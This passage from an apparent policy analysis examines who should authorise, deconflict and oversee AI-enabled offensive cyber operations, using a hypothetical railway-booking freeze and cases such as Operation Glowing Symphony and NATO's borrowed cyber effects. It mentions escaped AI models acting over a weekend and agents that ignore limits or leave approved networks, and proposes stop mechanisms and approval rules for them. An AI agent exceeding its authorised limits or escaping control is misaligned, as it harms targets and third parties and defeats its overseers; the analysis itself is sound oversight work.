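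General Josh Rudd, who heads Cyber Command, said that it carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25 per cent more than in 2024, and that he expected a further rise in 2026, according to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). Rudd did not explain what counts as a mission, so the total may include a lot of defensive work that never needed the president's approval. The increase also came seven years after NSPM-13, so a larger force, new wars or better tools could explain it instead. Still, 8,000 missions a year is about 22 a day, too many for one person to approve carefully.

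Political leaders can still intervene after delegating authority. In early 2025, officials said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had paused Cyber Command's offensive operations against Russia, as reported in 23ABC's *Defense Secretary Hegseth pauses the Pentagon's offensive cyberoperations against Russia*. The Pentagon later disputed this. If the officials were right, one order from the secretary stopped a whole class of operations, although the CIA and the National Security Agency could continue theirs.

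However, a leader can only stop an operation they know about, so the advance notice in the 2022 revision is valuable even if the White House doesn't approve the plans itself. The president's staff can ignore most plans and object to one that clashes with a summit. Congress gets notice after 48 hours, which is too late to stop an operation.

The level of authority required should probably depend on the operation. Lin (2022), in *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, thought the issue was poorly framed as a contest for power between the White House and the Pentagon. The case for delegation is strongest for frequent operations with small, reversible effects, particularly when a defender has little time. It is much weaker for the first attack on a country during a crisis, when a day's delay may do less harm than a mistaken escalation.

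### When one approval covers thousands of choices

Under PPD-20, an official had to predict whether "an operation" would have significant consequences. When human operators had a plan, the official could read it. With an AI agent, the official has to predict the results of steps that nobody has chosen yet. OpenAI's escaped models took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, so even an accurate description of an agent's goal can leave most of its actions unspecified.

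Small risks also add up. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in an operation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm. The chance of serious harm is then about 1 per cent, and a department head could fairly say that such harm is not reasonably likely. But if the command runs 8,000 such operations a year, it should expect about 80 of them to cause serious harm. These numbers are invented, and real failures would probably cluster, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Still, an official who approves one operation at a time could make a defensible decision every time and, over a year, approve many operations that cause serious harm.

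Someone therefore has to approve the total risk of using the agents, separately from the individual operations. The defence minister or someone more senior should make that decision, because a commander who judges only the next operation never considers the total risk. The minister would need to know how many copies of the agents the force plans to run, what each may do, and how often the agents have broken their limits.

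AI also breaks the usual link between an officer's rank and the damage they can do. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, Rudd supported letting commanders use cyber operations "at the lowest possible level", with strategic oversight. A junior commander with a small human team can attack only a few systems at once. With an agent that copies itself, the same commander might affect as many as a national headquarters once could. A force should therefore base the level of approval on the potential reach of the agent and its copies, not on the size of the unit launching it.

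Officials who cannot review thousands of individual choices can approve a class of them, as Canada does, but ministers there struggled to understand the classes even when people were choosing the individual steps. A year-long authorisation to "disrupt military logistics" would be far too broad for an AI agent, because it would let the software decide whether a civilian railway counts as military logistics. The more senior the official, the more the approval needs to describe effects that the official can understand, such as which services would stop and for how long.

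PPD-20 also required policy decisions to be broad enough to guide later proposals with "the same operational and risk parameters". This saves time when the same team repeats a familiar operation. Treating an AI agent's operation as a repeat of a human team's would be unsafe, even if the target is the same, because the agent may take a different route or respond differently when something goes wrong.

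Canada's rule on significant changes is more useful. A force could require its command to inform the minister when it replaces the agent's underlying model, gives the agent new tools, or finds that the agent has left its approved network. The Act's general wording could let the agency treat these as significant changes, but an explicit list would prevent an argument about it during an operation. The earlier approval should lapse after any of these events until someone renews it.

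The American defense secretary has 48 hours "following" a sensitive operation to notify Congress. If an AI agent worked inside a network for months and caused many small disruptions, it is unclear whether the 48 hours would start after the first disruption or after the agent withdrew. Congress might also receive only one notice for the whole period. It could require a notice after the first disruption and further notices at fixed intervals.

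Machine speed strengthens the case for delegating some decisions, especially in defence, but an attack that took weeks to prepare can usually wait a few hours for a minister to decide. Sutton told Congress in April 2026 that the Pentagon wanted to give the president and the secretary more options, which could leave them less time to examine each one.

A US programme may soon test some of this. A 2026 presidential memorandum set up a process for private companies to conduct offensive operations against cyber criminals with the government's express written approval. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that using AI agents in these operations makes a company more likely to exceed its approved limits, which could cost it a bond or expose it to civil claims. Financial penalties give companies a reason to control their agents, but would do little to deter an army spending public money. A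 closer equivalent for military commanders would be losing their delegated authority after a breach.

### The railway operation under each system

Under PPD-20, the plan to freeze the army's booking screens would almost certainly go to the president, because the adversary might retaliate and neither it nor the third state hosting the rented server has consented. Officials from other departments could raise Thursday's ceasefire talks. But the approval would not expire under the directive, so a president who agreed three weeks before the talks would have to remember to withdraw it.

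NSPM-13 might allow the defence secretary or the head of the cyber command to approve the freeze, if it fell within their delegated authority. This would be faster, so the agent might still have a working login when the answer came. Under the 2022 revision, the White House would see the plan well in advance and the foreign ministry's equivalent could dispute it. Because the two countries are not yet at war and political retaliation is at least a medium risk, the legislature would have to receive notice within 48 hours, a deadline that would fall after the six-hour freeze had ended.

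In Canada's system, the foreign minister's consent would bring in the person most likely to know about the talks. It would be a real check if the minister approved this freeze on a particular day, but a minister who had approved a year of disrupting the adversary's logistics might not know that anyone was about to target the railway. If the armed forces ran the operation under their own authority, the law would not require the foreign minister's consent.

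Japan's commission could not approve the operation under the 2025 laws, because the booking software is not being used in an attack. If the adversary were using the same server to attack hospitals, the commission could consider a measure to disable it. An independent body could still have the more limited role of checking the railway plan's claim that the freeze would leave passenger trains running, since its members would have less reason than the command to accept a convenient answer.

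For this operation, ministers and the commander should probably share the authority. The defence and foreign ministers should jointly approve the target, the use of the third state's server, and the freeze, with the head of government informed early enough to object. Their approval of the freeze should name the six-hour limit and expire before the talks begin. The commander should decide which army machines go on the approved list and certify that the agent has worked reliably in similar networks, since the ministers cannot judge either. If the command wants to keep a login afterwards, it should need the ministers' approval again, because an adversary that discovers the login next spring will hold the government responsible for it.

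An official outside the command should also judge how serious the operation's consequences could be. Otherwise the command could describe the freeze as a minor disruption, and the question would never reach the ministers.

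## Who else must take part in one operational command

The ministers and the commander who share authority over the railway operation lack information that others have. An intelligence officer knows how much the ally learns through the borrowed login, and an engineer knows that the agent sometimes ignores a limit when its tools fail.

The command must also deconflict its operations, which means checking that they will not damage the operations or sources of another agency or an ally. Inside one government, this mostly means finding out who else is using a network before disrupting it. This is awkward because the command reveals its target by asking, and the other agency may reveal a source if it answers honestly.

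An office can take part in one of three ways. If it holds a veto, the operation cannot go ahead until it agrees. If the command only has to consult it, the office can object, but the commander can overrule the objection and record why. If the command only has to inform it, the office is told about the operation and doesn't have to reply. Most offices would prefer a veto, but a command would rarely act if it gave one to every office.

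### What the other offices know

Intelligence agencies know which machines and logins are producing information and how long it would take to replace them. If the command uses one of those logins for sabotage, the agency loses the source while the command gets the credit, so an agency with an unlimited veto would tend to refuse. It would be better to let the agency suspend an operation that threatened a source until an official senior to both sides had compared the losses. The suspension needs a deadline, because without one it could block the operation indefinitely.

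Military lawyers know how the law classifies an action and which rules apply if no armed conflict has begun. If a lawyer finds an operation unlawful, it should not go ahead unless a more senior lawyer disagrees, because the commander knows less about the law. A lawyer who thinks a lawful operation is unwise should be able to say so but not veto it.

The foreign ministry knows what negotiations are under way and how other governments would react if the operation became public. Even when the foreign minister has consented, a ministry official working with the command is useful, because the official may hear on Tuesday night that Thursday's talks have moved to Wednesday. The official should be able to suspend the effect on the same terms as the intelligence agency can.

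Police know which servers belong to suspects they are watching and which belong to victims. Foreign adversaries frequently work through American-owned networks without the owners' knowledge (Rudd, 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Disrupting one of these servers could destroy evidence or warn a suspect. Consulting the police is normally enough, since they may be able to copy the evidence first. The police or prosecutors should hold a veto if the agent would pass through a domestic machine, because entering it might require a warrant.

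The civilian cyber agency, which helps protect networks at home, knows whether domestic systems share a flaw that the agent exploits. An adversary that captured the agent could use the same method against those systems. The command should consult the agency before launch and tell it when the operation will take place, so that it can watch for retaliation. But many flaws worth using abroad also exist somewhere at home, so an agency with a veto could block a large share of operations.

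Infrastructure operators know what else fails when a system stops. The command can't ask the adversary's railway, but a domestic rail company with similar software could explain whether frozen booking screens would also delay hospital supplies. Planners can ask about the software without mentioning a target. The operator would then not know about the operation, so it could not sensibly hold a veto. Rudd's command already exchanges information with more than a hundred companies through a voluntary programme, though the programme is mainly meant to find and remove threats.

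The people who built the AI system know how it tends to fail, what its logs mean and what changed in the latest version. Annett and Giordano (2025) propose dividing oversight among system architects, commanders who set the mission's limits, and field supervisors who can override the system. Their architects do most of their work before the operation. A commander may also need one on shift, for example when an agent reports finishing a six-hour job in eleven minutes. An engineer should hold a veto only on whether the current version of the agent keeps to the limits that everyone else is relying on.

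### The UK National Cyber Force

Britain's National Cyber Force, created in 2020, brings together staff from several of these offices: the Ministry of Defence, the defence science laboratory, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which recruits and runs human sources. The force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) describes a plan for roughly equal numbers from defence and intelligence under a single command. A planner who wants to disrupt a network can therefore work beside someone from the agency that collects intelligence from it.

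The commander of the National Cyber Force reports to both the head of the military's Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the director of GCHQ, according to the force's *About us* page. The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly accountable for what the force does.

Operations go through several approval stages, at which staff consider the feasibility, the plan, the benefits and the risks. Staff refine the intelligence and technical tools first and complete the authorisations just before they deploy anything. The force maintains that it is clear who signs off at each point, but it has kept most of the detail secret. It also tries to learn from proposals it did not approve. Other commands could easily do the same, and planners may learn from a refusal about a conflict that nobody had mentioned to them.

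People who work in one building can still have conflicting aims. An intelligence officer usually wants to stay in a network unnoticed, while a military planner may want an effect by a set date. The force lists the "often very different cultures, processes and professional experiences" of its partners as a challenge. Its public accounts contain no rule for resolving a disagreement between the commander's two superiors, which would presumably go to the two ministers. *The National Cyber Force that Britain Needs?* (2021) argued that ministers, rather than competition between the departments, should decide the future of offensive cyber as a whole.

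The partners seem to have taken turns commanding the force so far. The first commander came from GCHQ and the second from the armed forces, and the government has not yet named the third, according to The Record's *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*. The National Crime Agency, which leads the fight against organised crime, is a partner outside the force, so planners still have to ask whether the police are watching a server.

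The arrangement is sensibly designed, but almost all the evidence on how well it works comes from the National Cyber Force itself. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The National Cyber Force* criticised the government for setting it up with little public debate and leaving many practical questions open. The Record noted that the 2023 paper gave little detail on how the force applies its ethical standards.

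### The shared leadership of Cyber Command and the NSA

In the United States, one officer has led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spy agency, since the command was created in 2010. This arrangement, known as the dual hat, differs from Britain's, in which the commander answers to two superiors.

Supporters of the dual hat mainly argue that it is faster. If the command wants to disrupt a network and the NSA wants to keep listening to it, one leader who sees both sides can decide in minutes. Rudd, who holds both posts, told senators that the dual hat allows decisions "at the speed of war". Lt. Gen. William Hartman, who temporarily led both organisations in 2025, said it made operations more precise. A review under President Biden also found substantial benefits, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*.

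Critics answer that the two jobs are too big for one person, that the command hoards the NSA's resources, and that a uniformed officer should not run the world's largest spy agency. DefenseScoop reported that some also think the post gives one person too much power and that open military operations could clash with the NSA's secrecy.

The arrangement also makes both organisations depend on one appointment. When the Trump administration fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, both lost their permanent leader. The Senate confirmed Rudd in March 2026, ending nearly a year of uncertainty, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

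Much of the praise for shared leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command comes from people who have held the job, and there has been no period of separate leadership to compare it with. Practical difficulty may have counted for more than principle in the decision to keep it. The Record's sources said senior officials had dropped the idea of a split because it would take up to three years to dissolve the arrangement and another three to reassemble the organisations. Defense Secretary Hegseth reserved the right to review the arrangement. In September 2026, the NSA then began a rapid reorganisation into five "mission centers", a plan reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). It was unclear how this would change the NSA's relationship with Cyber Command.

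In deconfliction, the dual hat makes the same person responsible for weighing the loss of an intelligence source and for delivering the effect. The defence secretary may never hear that the NSA's staff objected, so the leader could be required to send the secretary a short note whenever the command overrules such an objection. The dual hat also doesn't cover CIA sources or FBI investigations, so the command still has to ask those agencies.

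### Whether the Autonomous Warfare Command would cover cyber

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described as a way to bring military drone operations together. Its approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The mission does not mention cyber, although the command's name could suggest that it would also control AI agents in networks.

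The project's stated purpose is to unite scattered drone programmes, though "unmanned capabilities" could be stretched to include software. For now, an official planning a cyber operation should assume that Cyber Command remains responsible and the new command has no part in the decision.

The new command may also take time to set up. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

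If the drone command does open, it and Cyber Command will still need to talk to each other. Drones depend on networks, so a cyber operation that disrupted a communications link could bring down friendly drones using it. Cyber Command should consult the drone command about such links. The two may also buy agents built on the same AI model, in which case either command should tell the other about a fault the day it finds one.

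### Companies that supply AI and companies that conduct operations

The commander of an AI-enabled operation may depend on a company that can update the model or cut off access to it. In NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each exception to two presidential assistants within 30 days.

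The clause followed a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop two contractual limits barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the clause settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open who decides what counts as lawful use. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits of lawful use.

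There is a good case for the clause. A company that switched off an agent halfway through a database change could do more damage than the agent would have, and its executives are not accountable to voters. The clause also protects human approval, because it is meant to stop a vendor from quietly replacing the model after an official has approved the agent.

But it also removes a possible way to stop an operation in an emergency. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because it could see how the group was using its models. A vendor that noticed a military agent attacking a water company would have to telephone the command and persuade someone to stop the agent. The command therefore needs its own stop mechanism and an officer on duty to take that call.

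The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the requirement as "prior approval", but the memorandum does not name the official who gives it. An urgent security fix could wait for days while offices work out whose approval it needs. A command could avoid this delay with an advance authorisation (approval given beforehand for a defined class of actions within stated limits) that covers small fixes but excludes any change to the model's behaviour.

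The second dispute concerns the August 2026 memorandum that lets vetted American firms, under government control, spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* describes the memorandum as a way to help federal law enforcement disrupt criminal organisations abroad, so no firm could use it to attack an army's railway bookings.

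The programme affects military commands because a firm might disrupt a server that Cyber Command is secretly using. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) therefore requires deconfliction between law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, War and Justice. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, run the programme. They may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A firm that finds it has exceeded its limits must stop and notify the government at once.

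A group that looks criminal may work for a foreign government. Under the memorandum, officials are to assume that it does not unless they have clear intelligence that it does. An operation against an apparent fraud ring could therefore become an unplanned attack on another state's hackers. The intelligence agencies are the most likely to know of such a link, which is a strong reason to give them more than an advisory role here.

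The firms may also have commercial reasons to propose particular targets, because they can make agreements with the businesses that supply them with threat information, though they must disclose these agreements to the government. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Harding (2026) thinks much will depend on how officials carry out the memorandum and how much risk companies will accept.

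The approval rule is ambiguous. One clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. A later clause has "the Program Executive Directors" review every package and approve it in writing. If Homeland Security's director objects to a Justice Department operation, the first clause suggests it can go ahead, while the second could mean it needs both signatures. The directors had 60 days to write operating procedures, which would be the obvious place to settle this.

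### What each seat costs

If five offices each have a 90 per cent chance of answering within an hour, independently of one another, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent (0.9⁵). With eight offices, it falls to 43 per cent. For all five to answer within the hour nine times out of ten, each would have to meet the deadline about 98 per cent of the time.

This assumes parallel clearance, in which the command asks every office at once. In serial clearance, each office receives the request only after the previous one has answered. Each office could also send the command a liaison officer with the power to decide. Suppose each liaison officer can settle nine requests in ten on the spot and refers the rest to the home office, which answers as quickly as before. The probability that one office answers within the hour then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the probability that all five do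 is 95 per cent.

The table compares the three on the further assumption that an office yet to answer has the same chance of answering in each minute. An answer then takes 26 minutes on average.

| Method | All five answers within an hour | Time within which 90 per cent of requests finish |
|---|---|---|
| Serial clearance | 8 per cent | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Parallel clearance | 59 per cent | 1 hour 41 minutes |
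| Liaison officers who can decide | 95 per cent | 41 minutes |

In practice, the offices' response times would be correlated. A holiday or a crisis slows several offices at once, and on a quiet day they may all reply within minutes. The 59 per cent figure is therefore too pessimistic on average, but the delays would cluster in crises, when the command most needs an answer.

Serial clearance is still reasonable during planning, when nobody needs an answer within the hour. The lawyer can then assess the plan after the intelligence agency has made its changes. In parallel clearance, a change that satisfies one office may force the command to ask the other four again.

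Using liaison officers is fast but takes many people. Covering one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so five seats take about 25. Liaison officers can also lose touch with their home offices, or come to want the operation to succeed as much as the commander does. A command can reduce the number of staff needed by requiring round-the-clock cover only on days when an agent may cause an effect. Each home office should also put in writing what its officer can decide alone.

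A second drawback of vetoes is that some will be mistaken. If five offices each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of sound operations, independently of one another, together they block about 23 per cent of them. That error rate may be acceptable for erasing a database, but not for disconnecting an infected laptop.

Consultation causes less delay than clearance because the command can set a deadline and go ahead if nobody objects. With parallel clearance, reducing the number of offices that hold vetoes from five to two raises the chance of getting the necessary answers within an hour from 59 to 81 per cent. A command could also reserve full clearance for a few operations. If each of the roughly 8,000 Cyber Command missions that Nextgov reported for 2025 had needed five answers, the offices would have had to give a combined total of about 110 answers a day.

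### A seating plan for the railway operation

The plan below leaves out the ministers, who approve the operation, and any allied officers.

| Office | What it can tell the commander | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | How much information would be lost with the login | Can suspend entry or the freeze for 12 hours |
| Foreign ministry official | Whether the ceasefire talks have moved | Can suspend the freeze for 12 hours |
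| Legal adviser | Which rules apply before a war has begun | Veto on lawfulness |
| Government AI engineer | Whether the agent keeps to the machine list and the six-hour limit | Veto on launch |
| Police | Whether they are investigating the firm that rents out the server | Consulted before entry |
| Civilian cyber agency | Whether railways at home are open to the same attack | Consulted before launch, then informed of the timing |
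| Domestic rail company | What else stops when booking screens freeze | Consulted about the software only |
| AI vendor | Known faults in the model | Consulted about faults, with no power to stop the agent |

A suspension sends the dispute to the ministers. If they have not decided after 12 hours, the operation stays on hold and the delay becomes their responsibility.

The legal adviser and the engineer already work in the command, so just before the freeze the commander needs answers from only two outside offices, the intelligence service and the foreign ministry. On the earlier figures, both would answer a telephone request within an hour 81 per cent of the time. Having liaison officers in the room would raise this to 98 per cent.

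Suppose that nobody has written these roles down. On Monday the intelligence service tells the command that it has "serious concerns" about using the login. The commander takes this as a veto and waits for the service to withdraw it, while the service thinks it has given advice and waits for the commander to decide. By Wednesday the login has stopped working, and the operation has failed although nobody refused it.

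The same confusion can also let an operation proceed. The command copies the foreign ministry into a message about the freeze. The ministry's duty officer assumes that somebody senior has already agreed and does not reply, and the commander takes the silence as consent. The lawyer has been asked only whether the freeze is lawful. The freeze begins during the talks, and the adversary's delegation walks out. At the inquiry, the commander says the ministry raised no objection, and the ministry says nobody asked for its approval.

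Both failures are easy to prevent. In each request, the command should put one question to one named person, set a deadline and explain what silence will mean. For an office with a veto or a power to suspend, silence should mean the operation waits and the question goes to that person's superior. For an office the command only consults, silence should mean the operation can go ahead. The answer should be "yes", "no" or "no objection", so that a duty officer with serious concerns has to choose one.

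## Operating through other countries and with allies

Even if every office at home approves the railway operation, it still depends on two foreign governments, and nobody in the command's own capital can consent for them. One is the third state, which does not know about the rented server, and the other is the ally that supplied the login.

### Three meanings of jurisdiction

Officials may use "jurisdiction" to mean the country where the computers are located, the country whose law binds the people operating them, or the country whose government is responsible for the result.

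NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) divides cyberspace into hardware, the code and data on it, and people's online identities. Only the hardware has a location, so jurisdiction depends on where the hardware is. If an operation uses a rented server in a third state, that state's police can seize the server, and its courts could try the people who used it, even if they never left their own country.

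Operators also remain bound by their own country's law, which can differ between agencies of the same government. Chesney (2018), in *Title 10 and Title 50 Issues When Computer Network Operations Impact Third Countries*, explained that US statute requires American covert action to comply only with the US Constitution and US statutes. Cyber Command also follows a general Defense Department policy of obeying international law. The CIA may therefore face fewer legal obstacles than the military when acting on the same foreign server.

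The state that runs an operation is responsible for it to other states. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey by the lawyers Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found allies agreed that a state cannot escape responsibility by using proxies or contractors. A state is also responsible for its own forces when they exceed their orders, so it would be unlikely to escape responsibility by arguing that an AI agent chose the route. An ally that supplies a login, knowing it will help another state break international law, may be responsible for that help.

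### Whether entering a foreign system breaches sovereignty

States agree that a foreign army may not cross their borders uninvited, but they disagree about whether it is comparable for an operator abroad to enter a computer in their territory without consent.

Britain takes the most permissive position. It regards sovereignty as a principle, not a separate rule that a cyber operation can break, and recorded a formal reservation to NATO's doctrine on this point. For operations below the use of force, the main limit it recognises is the ban on intervention, which covers coercion in matters that international law leaves to each state, such as running elections. An AI agent that passed through a foreign company's server and changed nothing there would not breach the ban, although it might well break local criminal law.

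France takes nearly the opposite view. Its armed forces ministry counts "any effects produced on French territory by digital means" as a breach of sovereignty when a foreign state causes them, as quoted in Michael Schmitt's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (Lieber Institute, 2020). The 55-member African Union's common position of January 2024 goes further, treating a state's unauthorised access to computer infrastructure on foreign territory as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm.

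Most NATO allies fall in between. Kasper and Veersalu found that these allies regard sovereignty as a rule, and would probably see a breach where an operation caused substantial harm but not where its effects were negligible. They judge operations between those extremes case by case. The United States has given Britain's position some support without clearly adopting it.

The British position gives operators more freedom, but also extends it to Britain's adversaries. Schmitt objects that many hostile operations against NATO countries would then break no international rule. Anyone approving an operation also has to consider that the host government will judge it by its own interpretation of the law. If British lawyers concluded that entering a server in Lyon was lawful, France could still treat it as a violation.

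Planners can now look up many of these interpretations in advance. By early 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery, 17 of NATO's 32 members had published national positions, and ten more were covered only by a joint EU declaration from November 2024. Belgium published its position in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia plans to revise its own. The other five members, Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, had published nothing, but that does not imply consent.

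The command's rented server is a harder case than a break-in. Because the command pays for the machine, its access may not count as "unauthorised", and an agent that only passes through might have no effect there that even France would recognise. The third state could still object that a foreign military was attacking someone from its territory without asking it. If the agent moved from the rented server to another customer's machine in the same building, the command could no longer argue that it had permission.

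### What the third state must do and what it may do

In 1946 British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice later held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights, and that Albania should have warned the ships. The court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without consent, even though Britain had a good reason to do so.

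Lawyers call Albania's duty "due diligence". Most NATO allies consider it binding in cyberspace, while Britain and the United States think it is not yet binding there. The duty covers only what a state knows about, so the third state in the railway operation does not breach it while unaware of the server.

That changes if the adversary traces the attack and sends the third state the server's address. The third state must then take reasonable steps to stop the misuse, probably by sending the police. If it does nothing, the adversary may accuse it of breaking the law as well and retaliate against it. The command would have exposed the third state to this risk without asking, which is a reason to seek consent even if Britain is right about sovereignty.

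The third state can also respond to the country that used its territory. It can expel diplomats or impose sanctions whether or not that country has broken international law. If that country has, the third state may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop or make amends. Countermeasures must be proportionate but need not be digital, so the third state might suspend an agreement that lets the command's aircraft cross its airspace. It does not have to publish its evidence first. It could use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and misuse of a server would fall far short of one.

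The law is unsettled on whether other countries may take countermeasures on the third state's behalf. Schmitt reports that Estonia's president argued in 2019 that they may, and that France took the opposite view the same year.

The command might defend the freeze as a countermeasure if the adversary's threats at the border are unlawful, but that defence would apply only to the adversary. The third state has done nothing wrong, so the command would need that state's consent or a plea of necessity, which requires a grave and imminent danger.

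If war breaks out, the third state may also have rights and duties as a neutral. A 1907 Hague convention allows a neutral country to leave its public telegraph cables open to both sides, but forbids the warring states to set up military communications stations on its territory. A rented server resembles both a public cable and a military station. NATO's doctrine leaves each member to interpret the law of neutrality for itself.

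### Operation Glowing Symphony

The best-documented dispute over host countries took place inside the US government in 2016. Cyber Command had set up Joint Task Force ARES to fight Islamic State online, under orders issued in May and June of that year (Martelle, 2018, *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*). The task force planned to log in to the group's administrator accounts with stolen passwords, delete its propaganda and lock its staff out.

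ISIS ran its media through about ten core accounts and servers, according to WNYC's *How The U.S. Hacked ISIS*, but the content could be almost anywhere. The Pentagon listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting it, according to current and former officials interviewed for Nakashima's *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* (2017).

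The director of national intelligence and the heads of the CIA, the FBI and the State Department wanted to notify the host countries, especially allies, because they feared those countries would otherwise cooperate less on intelligence, policing and counterterrorism. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that an existing authority to counter terrorists' use of the internet did not require notice. They expected no harmful side effects and warned that a leak could alert the target and reveal the command's methods to other adversaries.

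The Pentagon had wanted to start Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY at the end of September. According to U.S. Cyber Command's heavily redacted *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, some agencies formally refused to concur. When the head of Cyber Command could not resolve all their objections, the matter went to the defence secretary and then to committees of deputies and cabinet-level officials, who changed the plan. The delay prevented the command from doing something "as originally designed", but the government redacted what it was.

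The operation began in November. Nakashima reported that the government notified about 15 countries but acted in only five or six. About nine or ten governments thus learned of an operation that did not take place in their countries, which gives some support to the Pentagon's worry about leaks. The released documents also say that an adversary "exploited" an opportunity connected with the operation. Redactions hide who the adversary was and what happened, so it is unclear from the passage whether notifying other countries did any damage.

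Germany was the most sensitive case because Edward Snowden's leaks had revealed a few years earlier that the NSA had intercepted Chancellor Merkel's calls. Chesney wrote that the Germans had apparently received some kind of notice but no request for consent, and were unhappy. Notice gives a host government time to prepare and object, but the government can refuse only if it is asked for consent, and only its consent removes the legal problem.

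Cyber Command considered the operation a success because it used up the group's time and resources, but intelligence officers concluded after about a month that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored its content or moved it to new servers. If the officers were right, the United States had strained relations with an ally for a modest gain.

U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* reported further problems with the process. Each mission needed an assessment of the intelligence that might be lost, a political-military assessment, a legal review and a plan, and staff struggled to finish the political-military assessments on time. The command also admitted that its communication plan was adequate during planning but "waned during execution".

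These frustrations helped motivate the looser rules of 2018, according to *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020). NSPM-13 reduced the number of American agencies that had to agree, but it could not change what Germany or any other host country was entitled to expect.

Cyber Command also proposed passing some targets to coalition partners, according to Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). If a partner acts on servers in its own territory, under its own law, the operation needs no foreign consent. But the United States would have to share target information it normally withholds.

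### How NATO borrows cyber effects

NATO does not carry out offensive cyber operations itself. Major General Wolfgang Renner, who then led its Cyberspace Operations Centre, told a conference that NATO would instead integrate effects "from the allies who are willing to volunteer" (Breaking Defense, 2018). NATO calls these effects Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies, or SCEPVA.

When a NATO commander wants to disrupt an enemy's supply system, the commander requests that effect, and each member decides case by case whether to offer it. The member that volunteers then plans and carries out the operation under its own command, and may set its own limits. NATO doctrine requires this arrangement for any operation outside the networks that NATO has permission to use, even a defensive one. Offensive operations must normally also be part of a mission approved by the North Atlantic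 Council, where every member has a seat.

NATO members keep national control of their cyber weapons mainly to protect secrecy. JAPCC's *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance* explains that an adversary can copy a cyber weapon once someone has used it, and will eventually fix the flaw it relied on. A member that described its method to the 31 others would be more likely to lose it.

The NATO commander may therefore have to rely on an effect without knowing how it works or how far it could spread. *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026), from the NATO-affiliated research centre C2COE, defends this arrangement as practical because cyber capabilities belong to individual states. That defence is fair when the alternative is no effect at all. The arrangement works less well if the commander suddenly needs to stop the operation, because only the contributing country can give that order.

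The separation also makes human control harder to promise. If an ally uses an AI agent, the person who approves its actions sits in that ally's capital and follows that ally's rules. The doctrine does not require the ally to tell the NATO commander that it is using an agent. The doctrine dates from January 2020, before such agents existed, but NATO is reviewing it. Meanwhile, a commander could make each request conditional on the ally disclosing whether an agent will act alone, when the effect will start and end, and whom to call to stop it.

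The wording of a request can be misunderstood. NATO's doctrine defines "neutralise" as making malicious code permanently incapable of doing further harm, while in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents the effect could be temporary. "Disrupt" is a better word for the railway freeze, because under the doctrine it normally comes with a start and stop time.

### When partners disagree about the law

NATO's members adopted its cyber doctrine by consensus, but some put their own doctrine first. The United States recorded that its personnel would use American doctrine wherever differences remained. The Royal Danish Defence College publishes a cyber doctrine that overrides NATO's where the two conflict.

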